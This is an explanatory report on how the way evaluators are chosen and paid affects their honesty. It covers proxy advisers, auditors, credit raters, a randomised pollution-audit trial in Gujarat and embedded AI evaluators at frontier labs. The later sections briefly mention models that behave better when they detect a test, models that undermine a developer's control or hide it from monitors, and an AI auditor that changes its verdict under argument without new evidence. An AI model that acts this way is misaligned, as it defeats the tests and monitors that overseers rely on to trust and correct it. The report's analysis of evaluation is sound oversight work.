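Critics object that two foreign-owned firms sway decisions at thousands of companies without owning any shares in them. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, has accused them of supplying inaccurate information and making investors lazy. Both firms have opposed his pay in the past, which gives him a personal reason to dislike them but doesn't make him wrong. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog article (2021), Matsusaka and Shu warned that if passive funds follow ISS mechanically, activists can win the funds' votes by capturing ISS instead of persuading the funds.

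Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Other People’s Votes*, offer the fullest defence of advisers. They accept that shareholders put too little effort into voting, but blame free-riding, which would exist even without advisers. Advisers reduce the problem by spreading the cost of research over many clients. Investors can also choose their adviser, customise its rules and decide which votes to examine themselves. Hu and colleagues predict that if governments weaken advisers, investors will mostly defer to management instead of doing more research.

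Nadya Malenko co-wrote both the 25-point estimate and the theory in which a good adviser makes votes worse, so she is well placed to see both sides. The prediction about deference seems right for small funds, which would have no good substitute for the advice. It is less certain for large funds, which already do some research and might do more if they stopped buying advice.

Hu and colleagues propose requiring advisers to flag recommendations that involve high stakes, difficult trade-offs or facts peculiar to one company. They would also give fund managers a legal duty to apply some human judgement where a vote calls for it. Some clients already get alerts like the proposed flags, but only if they ask, and the least attentive clients don't. Flags are inexpensive and address the right problem, though an adviser that writes its own flags would still decide which recommendations get its clients'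 attention.

### How quickly an adviser can lose its influence

American regulation helped create demand for proxy advisers. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required fund managers to adopt voting policies and disclose their votes, and made clear that they could rely on an independent adviser's policies. A small fund could then pay an adviser to do most of the work. Regulators can also discourage reliance they once encouraged, as they later did with rating agencies' bond ratings.

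In 2020 the SEC imposed new restrictions on advisers, and in 2022, under a different administration, it withdrew most of them. Three appeals courts have since issued conflicting rulings. Pressure on advisers grew in 2025. Texas passed a law that puts extra burdens on advisers when they recommend voting against management and could expose them to many lawsuits, and at least thirteen other states have proposed similar laws. Two House committees opened investigations. In December 2025 President Trump criticised advisers for supporting diversity and environmental policies and ordered the SEC's chairman to review the rules on them. Citing "significant competition concerns", the Justice Department has also withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

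On 2 December 2026 the SEC issued guidance that reduces the need for voting advice. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), managers of index funds and other passive strategies may stop voting, abstain, pass the decision to their clients, or cast their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders (mirror voting). A day later the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, urged fund managers to rely less on any single source of advice, according to *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (EconoTimes, 2026).

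Some large customers had already left. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management division became the first major investment firm to cut ties with proxy advisers, and Wells Fargo followed the same month. Together they manage more than $7 trillion, and both are moving to in-house systems that use AI. Broadridge, which distributes and processes votes for many companies, is developing an AI tool that extracts the relevant facts from company documents and leaves the recommendation to the investor. Broadridge reports that the tool is 95% accurate before any human review.

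A large client can therefore leave an adviser within months, even if the advice hasn't got worse, as long as the client has an alternative and a political or commercial reason to use it. But the loss of $7 trillion in clients probably overstates how much influence advisers have lost, because large investors tend to follow them least. The small funds that follow them most have no research staff and will find it harder to leave until they can buy a cheap AI tool. Governments have moved more slowly than clients, and the SEC's reversals since 2020 show that a later administration could restore some of what this one takes away.

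Even when fund managers pass votes to their clients, proxy advisers may still shape how those votes are cast. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, point out that in the large fund managers' existing schemes, investors pick from a menu of voting policies that proxy advisers design and administer. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative that learns their preferences and votes for them, but nobody yet knows how faithfully its votes would reflect those preferences.

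AI tools could also recreate the problem they are meant to solve, because if hundreds of funds use the same language model, its mistakes will affect all their votes, just as ISS's did. Hu and colleagues add that automated advice is cheap and human review is expensive, so competition will push funds to skip the review. They also think the hidden biases of language models are largely unknowable. When an adviser publishes its guidelines, clients can at least see some of its leanings.

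### Why biased advice can still be useful

Voters in ordinary elections have even less reason than shareholders to study what they are voting on. In November 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures on insurance reform. Insurers backed some and opposed others. Only Proposition 103 passed. Consumer activists had supported it and insurers had opposed it.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked them how they had voted, what they knew about the contents of the ballot measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the well-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted quite differently.

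Lupia's evidence shares a weakness with the early studies of ISS. People who knew where the insurers stood may have differed from other voters in ways that also affected their votes, and one survey in one county can't rule that out. People can also vote like the well-informed and still vote incorrectly, though comparing the two groups is probably the best available measure when voters want different things.

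The insurers were not trying to help drivers, and that is what made their position so useful. Suppose a driver thinks a measure is equally likely to help or hurt drivers. Insurers oppose 90% of the measures that help drivers, because lower premiums cut their profits, and 20% of those that hurt drivers. If they oppose this one, the probability that it helps drivers is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.2}\approx 82\%.$$

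A driver who always votes against the insurers' advice will be right 85% of the time, while one who mistakes them for a neutral expert and follows their advice will be right only 15% of the time. For a driver who knows the insurers' interests, their advice is more useful than that of a neutral adviser who was right 70% of the time.

A biased adviser is useful only if the bias is predictable and the adviser's position depends on the facts. If insurers opposed every measure, drivers would learn nothing from their opposition. Drivers also have to know who is speaking, which is harder when an interest group campaigns under a neutral name. Advice against the adviser's known interest is especially informative. If an insurer opposed a measure likely to raise its own profits, drivers would have a strong reason to vote against it. Insurers' support for a measure, however, would be a reason for doubt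 even if a consumer group also supported it.

Shareholders can make the same kind of correction. An investor who knows that ISS tends to oppose management too often can accept its endorsements and look more closely at its objections. To do this, the investor needs to know the direction and rough size of ISS's bias. An AI tool with an unknown bias is harder to correct for, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

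## How does choosing and paying an evaluator change what it reports?

When an auditor depends on the company it audits, its bias is harder for outsiders to correct for than an insurer's. Voters know what insurers want, but outsiders rarely know how much the auditor would lose by upsetting the company. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) treated audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. An auditor can be good at discovering problems and still have a financial reason not to report them.

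An auditor that hides a problem is more likely to keep the client, but it risks losing its other clients if anyone finds out. In simplified form, leniency pays when

$$\ell\, C > d\, R,$$

where $C$ is what the client's future business is worth to the auditor, $\ell$ is the chance that an honest report drives the client away, $R$ is the value of the auditor's other business, and $d$ is the chance that someone detects the leniency and the auditor loses that business.

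Suppose an auditor has a client worth $2 million that is 50% likely to leave after an honest report. Honesty then costs the auditor $1 million on average. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of being caught, and the auditor would then lose $8 million of other business, leniency costs $0.8 million on average and is the cheaper choice. Doubling the chance of detection raises that cost to $1.6 million, which makes honesty cheaper.

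The same condition limits how much of an auditor's business can safely come from one client. With these probabilities, the limit is $d/(\ell+d)$, or about 17%, and the auditor profits from leniency toward any client above it. If the chance of detection is 20%, the limit rises to 29%. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent because they have more business from other clients to lose. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats a varied set of paying clients as the main private incentive for good audits.

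A new client can have leverage over its auditor even if the fee looks low. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain DeAngelo's reasoning. The first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors competing for the job bid below this cost and expect to make up the loss later. If a first audit costs $1 million and the winning bid is $700,000, the auditor needs several more years of fees to recover the $300,000. If the client threatens to leave after one year, the auditor stands to lose that money.

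Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that the cost of audits falls in this way, and that the link between an auditor's size and its ability to discover problems was vague. Early tests of whether large firms provided better audits were inconclusive. Arthur Andersen is a famous counterexample. It was one of the world's largest accounting firms when it overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, an energy company that also paid it millions in consulting fees (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). Andersen had a great deal of other business at stake, which it then lost. But the staff who handle one account may depend on it much more than their firm does, so a firm's size can be a poor guide to their incentives.

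### Shopping among honest raters

A company can get a flattering report without corrupting anyone by asking several raters and publishing only the best result. Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became noticeably inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute this later inflation to the growing complexity of the assets that agencies were rating.

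Suppose a complex bond is worth 100, and two honest agencies are each equally likely to value it at 90 or 110. Each agency is right on average. But if the issuer publishes only the higher figure, investors will see 110 three times out of four and 90 otherwise, an average of 105. If the bond were simple and the errors were 1 instead of 10, the average would be only 100.5. A third honest agency would raise the average for the complex bond to 107.5.

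In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), agencies can also lie, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency names its fee, studies the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, and it never pays for a bad one. An agency that discovers a bad investment must therefore choose between lying and earning nothing. It lies if

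$$\text{fee} > e\,p\,\rho,$$

where $e$ is the precision of its research, $p$ is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and $\rho$ is the value of its reputation, which it loses if an investment it lied about defaults. For an agency that is right 80% of the time and has a reputation worth $10 million, a 50% default rate makes lying worthwhile only for a fee above $4 million. If only 10% of bad investments default, as might happen in a boom, a fee above $0.8 million is enough.

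Competition can do harm in this model even if nobody lies. Suppose half of all investments are good and each agency is right 80% of the time. With a single honest agency, an investment with a good rating is 80% likely to be good. Two honest agencies disagree on 32% of investments, and those investments are only 50% likely to be good, the same as if nobody had rated them. When the ratings disagree, the issuer publishes the good one and hides the bad one. Sophisticated investors notice that a rating is missing, but trusting investors still think the investment is 80% likely to be good, and they buy too much of it.

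Bolton and colleagues find that, under a wide range of assumptions, investors and issuers together are better off with one credit rating agency than with two. The harm comes from the issuer's freedom to choose between agencies. Competition doesn't make inflated ratings more profitable, because a second good rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so each of two agencies can charge less for an inflated rating than a monopolist could. As evidence, they cite Becker and Milbourn (2009), which found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch became a stronger competitor.

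Competition can also make honesty more expensive. A driver whose car fails an emissions test will probably have to return to the same garage next year if it is the only one in town, but can switch to a more lenient one if there are five others nearby. In DeAngelo's terms, nearby competitors raise $\ell$, the chance that honesty drives a customer away. The auditor in the earlier example does better to be lenient when its client is 50% likely to leave. If that chance were only 20%, it would do better to be honest, because honesty would cost it $0.4 million and leniency $0.8 million.

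Ho (2019) finds that the quality of financial audits is highest at an intermediate level of competition. A monopolist has little reason to work hard, while auditors in a very competitive market earn so little from audits that they concentrate on other sources of income.

Bolton and colleagues recommend both making issuers pay a rating agency before they learn the rating and requiring them to disclose every rating they commission. The agency then no longer gains by inflating the rating, and issuers can't hide bad ones. But an agency that gets its fee whatever it finds has less reason to do careful research, so someone needs to oversee its methods. Disclosure also can't stop an issuer from working out in advance which agency's methods will favour it and asking only that one.

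AI developers could shop in the same way. If three honest evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault, there is a 49% chance that at least one will give the model a clean report. If the developer published only that report, readers could tell that two were missing if a public register had listed every evaluation the developer commissioned before the results were known.

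### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make them more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that researchers ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send its report to the factory and the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking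 and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples, and the regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly read them.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the trial. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system, which differed from the usual one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
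- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

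Towards the end, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| The colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |
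| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors also missed some very clean plants. They seem to have written down an unremarkable number safely within the limit, whatever the plant was emitting. The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but readings still clustered just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), which suggests that some auditors still made up numbers.

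About six months after the last audit, plants under the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had been dirty before.

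The share of pollution readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better reports therefore changed the behaviour of plants that expected severe punishment, but had little effect on plants that would probably have received a warning letter.

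Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the results might have weakened over a longer period if auditors had learned to collude with the colleges.

### Which part of the reform worked

The trial shows that the four changes worked in combination, but the random assignment can't show how much each contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each change separately.

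The reform did more than attract honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the reform than at an ordinary plant. Extra income alone can't explain this difference, because a firm could have spent the money on better work at all its plants.

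The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, and there was no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, though something else could have changed at the start of that year. The evidence about repeat checks is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants after the colleges had recently checked their work at one, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

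DeAngelo's condition helps to explain why each change might depend on the others. Random assignment cuts $\ell$ to zero, since a plant can't replace an auditor that gives it a bad report. But the plant could still offer a bribe, and repeat checks make the auditor demand a larger one. With repeat checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Without either, auditors would probably just keep higher pay as profit. And if the fee were below the cost of taking samples, even a randomly assigned auditor would have to cut corners.

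Gujarat's old rules also show the limits of rotation, a common proposal for making auditors independent. Plants had to change auditors after three years, but this did little good because every plant still chose its own auditor, and lenient firms were attractive to all of them.

### Who should pay AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose a central fund for AI, called the AI Assessment Fund. The leading developers would pay into it, and the fund would choose and pay evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, set standards for evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a fixed period. Evaluators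 would also have a protected way to report interference.

A pooled fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. If five developers contribute equally and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses 20% of its income, while an evaluator with a direct contract would lose the whole contract. But evaluators would still depend on the industry. All five developers might dislike a finding that their shared approach to safety doesn't work, and a voluntary fund could lose all its income at once. A compulsory levy would prevent this, as long as the companies didn't control who ran the fund. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and auditors were picked at random, so the plants had no say in either.

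Foundation grants let evaluators work without payment from the developer, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Grants can also make evaluators dependent on the foundation. If a foundation funds evaluators because it worries about AI, an evaluator that repeatedly finds little danger may fear losing its next grant. DeAngelo's condition still applies, but the evaluator now has a reason to exaggerate risks to please a foundation rather than to be lenient to please a client. An evaluator with several funders that want different things would be less exposed to such pressure than one that relies on a single developer or foundation.

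A fund or a grant doesn't give an evaluator a reason to do difficult work well. The evaluator receives the same amount whatever it finds, so it can save money by running a few easy tests. Bolton and colleagues saw the same weakness in paying rating agencies in advance.

### Rewards for vigilance

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) shows how paying evaluators for each danger they find can fail. In its model, a government wants auditors to invest in good tools for testing AI but can't tell which ones do. Good tools cost an auditor 1 unit more than it earns from clients and catch 60% of unsafe companies. An auditor without them breaks even and catches none. Companies can tell whether their auditor has good tools, and some behave safely only if it does.

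A government bounty for catching unsafe companies can fail because a good auditor prevents the behaviour that would earn it money. Suppose the bounty is 1.2 for each unsafe company caught. If an auditor buys good tools, the companies it audits become safe and it has nobody to catch. It loses 1, while an auditor without the tools loses nothing. Auditors therefore stop investing in tools, and companies become unsafe again.

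Bova recommends paying every auditor 1.2 and taking the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company. An auditor that spends 1 on good tools keeps the payment, because the companies it audits behave safely, and so earns 0.2. An auditor without good tools lets an unsafe company through and ends up with nothing. In simulations where auditors and companies copy whoever is doing well, many auditors invest in good tools, but some become complacent after a period of safety, and unsafe behaviour returns.

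The reward works less well if companies would be unsafe whoever audited them, because even a good auditor would miss some of them and lose its payment. With Bova's figures, a good auditor would keep the payment only 36% of the time, so the reward would have to exceed about 2.8 to make good tools worthwhile. Bova warns that a reward this large would also lead auditors to slow down companies whose products carry little risk.

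The proposal depends even more on the government discovering what auditors miss. If the government discovers a miss with probability $m$, an auditor without good tools keeps the reward $g$ the rest of the time. Investing is then better only if

$$g - 1 > (1-m)\,g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad g\,m > 1.$$

A reward of 1.2 times the cost of the tools is enough only if the government discovers at least 83% of misses. If it discovers 20% of them, the reward must be more than five times the cost. Some failures of AI systems would be obvious, such as an agent breaking into another company's network. But a hidden fault might do no harm for years, and by then the auditor may have spent the money or closed. The model also assumes that companies can see an auditor's quality while the government can't. If the government could also learn an auditor's quality, perhaps by asking the companies' engineers, it could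 pay for quality directly.

Gujarat's bonus also avoided the problem with bounties, because it paid auditors as much for correctly reporting a clean plant as for correctly reporting a dirty one. Auditors therefore lost nothing when plants cleaned up. This was possible because someone could measure the pollution again to check the reports.

### Would the Gujarat remedy work for AI?

Random assignment requires several competent evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the trial's first year, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. Engineering colleges that would never compete with the auditors for these plants could check their work. But only a handful of organisations can test a leading AI model for deception. A random draw between two of them would still stop the developer from choosing, but a fund would find it hard to drop one that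 did poor work. The organisation that repeated the tests might also be a rival with a reason to find fault, or a close colleague with a reason not to. A government institute with enough staff would be better placed to repeat them.

Frequent changes of evaluator could also waste scarce expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments should also suit an AI evaluator that needs months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models. A long assignment still protects independence if the developer can't end it early or choose the next evaluator.

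Repeating 20% of checks deters less when an evaluator does few evaluations. If an auditor falsifies its readings on ten visits, there is an 89% chance that someone will recheck at least one. If an evaluator conducts two assessments a year and slants both, the chance is only 36%. To match the deterrent in Gujarat, someone would have to repeat about two-thirds of the assessments. Each repeat would be expensive, but there would be few of them.

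A harder problem is that honest evaluators can get different results. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator that runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If a second evaluator repeats the test, there is about a 47% chance that only one of them will see it. Gujarat's bonus scheme reduced the effect of chance by averaging the results for nine pollutants. An evaluator with two assessments a year has much less to average, so a bonus for matching the repeat check would often penalise it for differences due to chance. The evaluator might also avoid unusual tests, because a second evaluator would be less likely to confirm the findings.

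An AI model's test results are in one respect easier to check than a chimney's emissions, because a developer can save the exact version tested and the evaluator can keep a full record of every run. A second evaluator can then check whether the tests took place, whether the scoring was right and whether the report left out anything alarming. This would catch the worst abuse in Gujarat, which was reporting measurements that nobody had taken. It wouldn't show whether the first evaluator had chosen the right tests. And if the model behaved well whenever it detected a test, both evaluators would reach the same wrong conclusion.

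AI could make these checks much cheaper, but an AI checker can be persuaded to change its verdict without good reason. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* tested this by having one AI system defend a series of doubtful decisions while another audited them. The auditor often spotted the missing evidence at first. When the first system was allowed to reply, the auditor changed its verdict to some form of approval in 12% of cases, even though the reply contained no new evidence. Instructing the auditor to stay independent cut that rate to 4%. It wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the first system couldn't reply. The experiment was small and used deliberately borderline cases, but it suggests that in repeat checks of any kind, a developer may answer an objection, but the checker should withdraw it only if the answer contains new evidence or shows that the objection was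 mistaken.

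## What do AI evaluators depend on from the companies they assess?

METR charges developers nothing for its assessments, so no developer can punish it by withholding a fee, but it still needs things that only developers can supply. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access to models and free tokens, the small units of text that developers charge for. An evaluator embedded in a company also needs a place to work, staff who will answer questions and an invitation to come back. An evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models can't get them anywhere else, whereas an accountant who loses a client can look for another.

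METR says its need for strong working relationships with AI companies influenced choices it made when assessing four of them in early 2026. It let any company withdraw without public notice until the company approved the release of its private information. It contested redactions only when they seemed important, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't fully defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

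Letting companies withdraw from an assessment without telling readers is more troubling than leaving out a weak claim, which is often just good editing. Undisclosed withdrawals could make a report misleading even if every sentence in it were true. If ten companies joined an assessment and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see eight reassuring results and never learn about the other two.

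Developers need evaluators too, but they can usually choose among several. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and it could keep that pledge by working with any credible evaluator. METR, an independent evaluator, can study the most capable models at only a handful of companies, so it has more to lose from a dispute with one of them than the company does.

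### The agreements of late 2026

Evaluators used to work under much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything. One clause made both their work and the contract terms confidential, so they also needed permission to disclose what they had agreed to. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers did publish reports. OpenAI offered to pay all the testers regardless of their findings, though some declined.

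In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later pledged to do the same. The agreements that followed differ widely. Dashes in the table mark gaps in the comparison.

| Evaluator and company | Duration | Access | Payment | Who approves staff | What the company may redact | What the evaluator can't publish | Where disputes go |
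|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, from October | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | None | — | Narrow categories set in advance | Redacted details | METR may criticise redactions in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | — | — | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Employees' statements, unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts itself | — |
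| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Model versions and records from one large training run | None | — | Confidential information | — | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Results about internal-only models | OpenAI's contact, then its executives and a board committee |
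| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | The internal workings of models during training | — | — | Confidential information | — | — |

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest to an employee's. According to Anthropic, METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

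Anthropic had a broader right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after that announcement. It could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. The terms of each assessment therefore matter as much as a company's general description of its policy.

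METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It will look especially for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose what to investigate and design its own experiments, but only within that run and the agreed access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team will investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control during training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Under a rule in Apollo's agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the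 conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning about a model, and no document records it, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI agrees that it happened. If only a few people knew about the warning, even asking OpenAI to confirm the claim might reveal who had talked. The engineer would have to consider that risk when deciding whether to speak.

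The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could leave a larger gap. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They will be able to read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks. But the public report will cover only released models. If the tests worked well on those models but failed on a newer internal one, the report would include only the success.

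The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those Transluce can't publish. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, including with complaints about access or redactions. This makes the limits on publication less damaging, because people with some authority over OpenAI will know about a failure even if customers and officials don't. How much this helps depends on whether the committee acts on bad news that outsiders can't see.

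### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the evaluators have narrow assignments and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

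Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Internal messages could do the same. Evaluators can only ask for documents they suspect exist, but by reading a team's messages they might come across a problem nobody thought to mention. Messages also show what staff thought before they knew an outsider would ask.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says these assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Evaluators can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. It presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that Altman's pledge of 12 September went further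 and that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention it.

Limited pilots might be a reasonable start for a company that had never worked with embedded evaluators, but the critics are right that Altman promised more. Transluce has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, yet it says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The pilots still have some value, because Transluce will see internal tests and transcripts that outside evaluators have rarely seen. It intends to return in early 2027 with broader access.

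Apollo also accepted less than it had asked for. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for giving evaluators the same level of access as employees. It argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Two months later, Apollo agreed to limited access for what it calls a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation.

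### Which limits have good reasons?

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from criminals and competitors. Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the October assessment were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is partly commercial, but it can also be about safety if faster progress by competitors leaves less time to make models safe. Outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

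Evaluators can also leak secrets accidentally. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers didn't reach any sensitive information. Each organisation that stores a developer's secrets gives thieves another target, so it makes sense to have evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment. Security is a weaker reason to restrict whom evaluators can talk to once they are inside.

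Evaluators have reason to keep their test questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google couldn't see an evaluator's test prompts. Such an arrangement would be particularly useful to governments and to people who test for hacking skills, because their questions may themselves be sensitive.

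A coalition of evaluators and researchers has tried to define which limits are acceptable. In September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. Developers shouldn't own them, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on their findings.
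- A developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Developers may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a set time.
- Developers shouldn't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive a bad report.
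- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

OpenAI does well on the second condition, since its four evaluators study different things, but it clearly fails the fifth. Anthropic comes close to meeting the condition on access. Its right to redact any non-public information in METR's October assessment went beyond the Forum's permitted reasons, though it used that right only for information it considered commercially or strategically dangerous. Neither company's terms offer evaluators much protection against the most likely form of retaliation, which is not inviting them back.

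The letter isn't a neutral standard, because several signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better access. But the terms evaluators later accepted show how little power they had to insist on that access. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed in a personal capacity in September, and in November Transluce accepted a six-week pilot with far less access than the signatories demanded.

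In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels that rank audits by how much their conclusions depend on the company's honesty. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months belong near the bottom. METR's work at Anthropic is continuous, but METR observes the company using equipment and tools that Anthropic supplies. METR might catch careless or overoptimistic claims, but it would have much more trouble finding a project that Anthropic had decided to hide.

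### What an evaluator can tell readers about its limits

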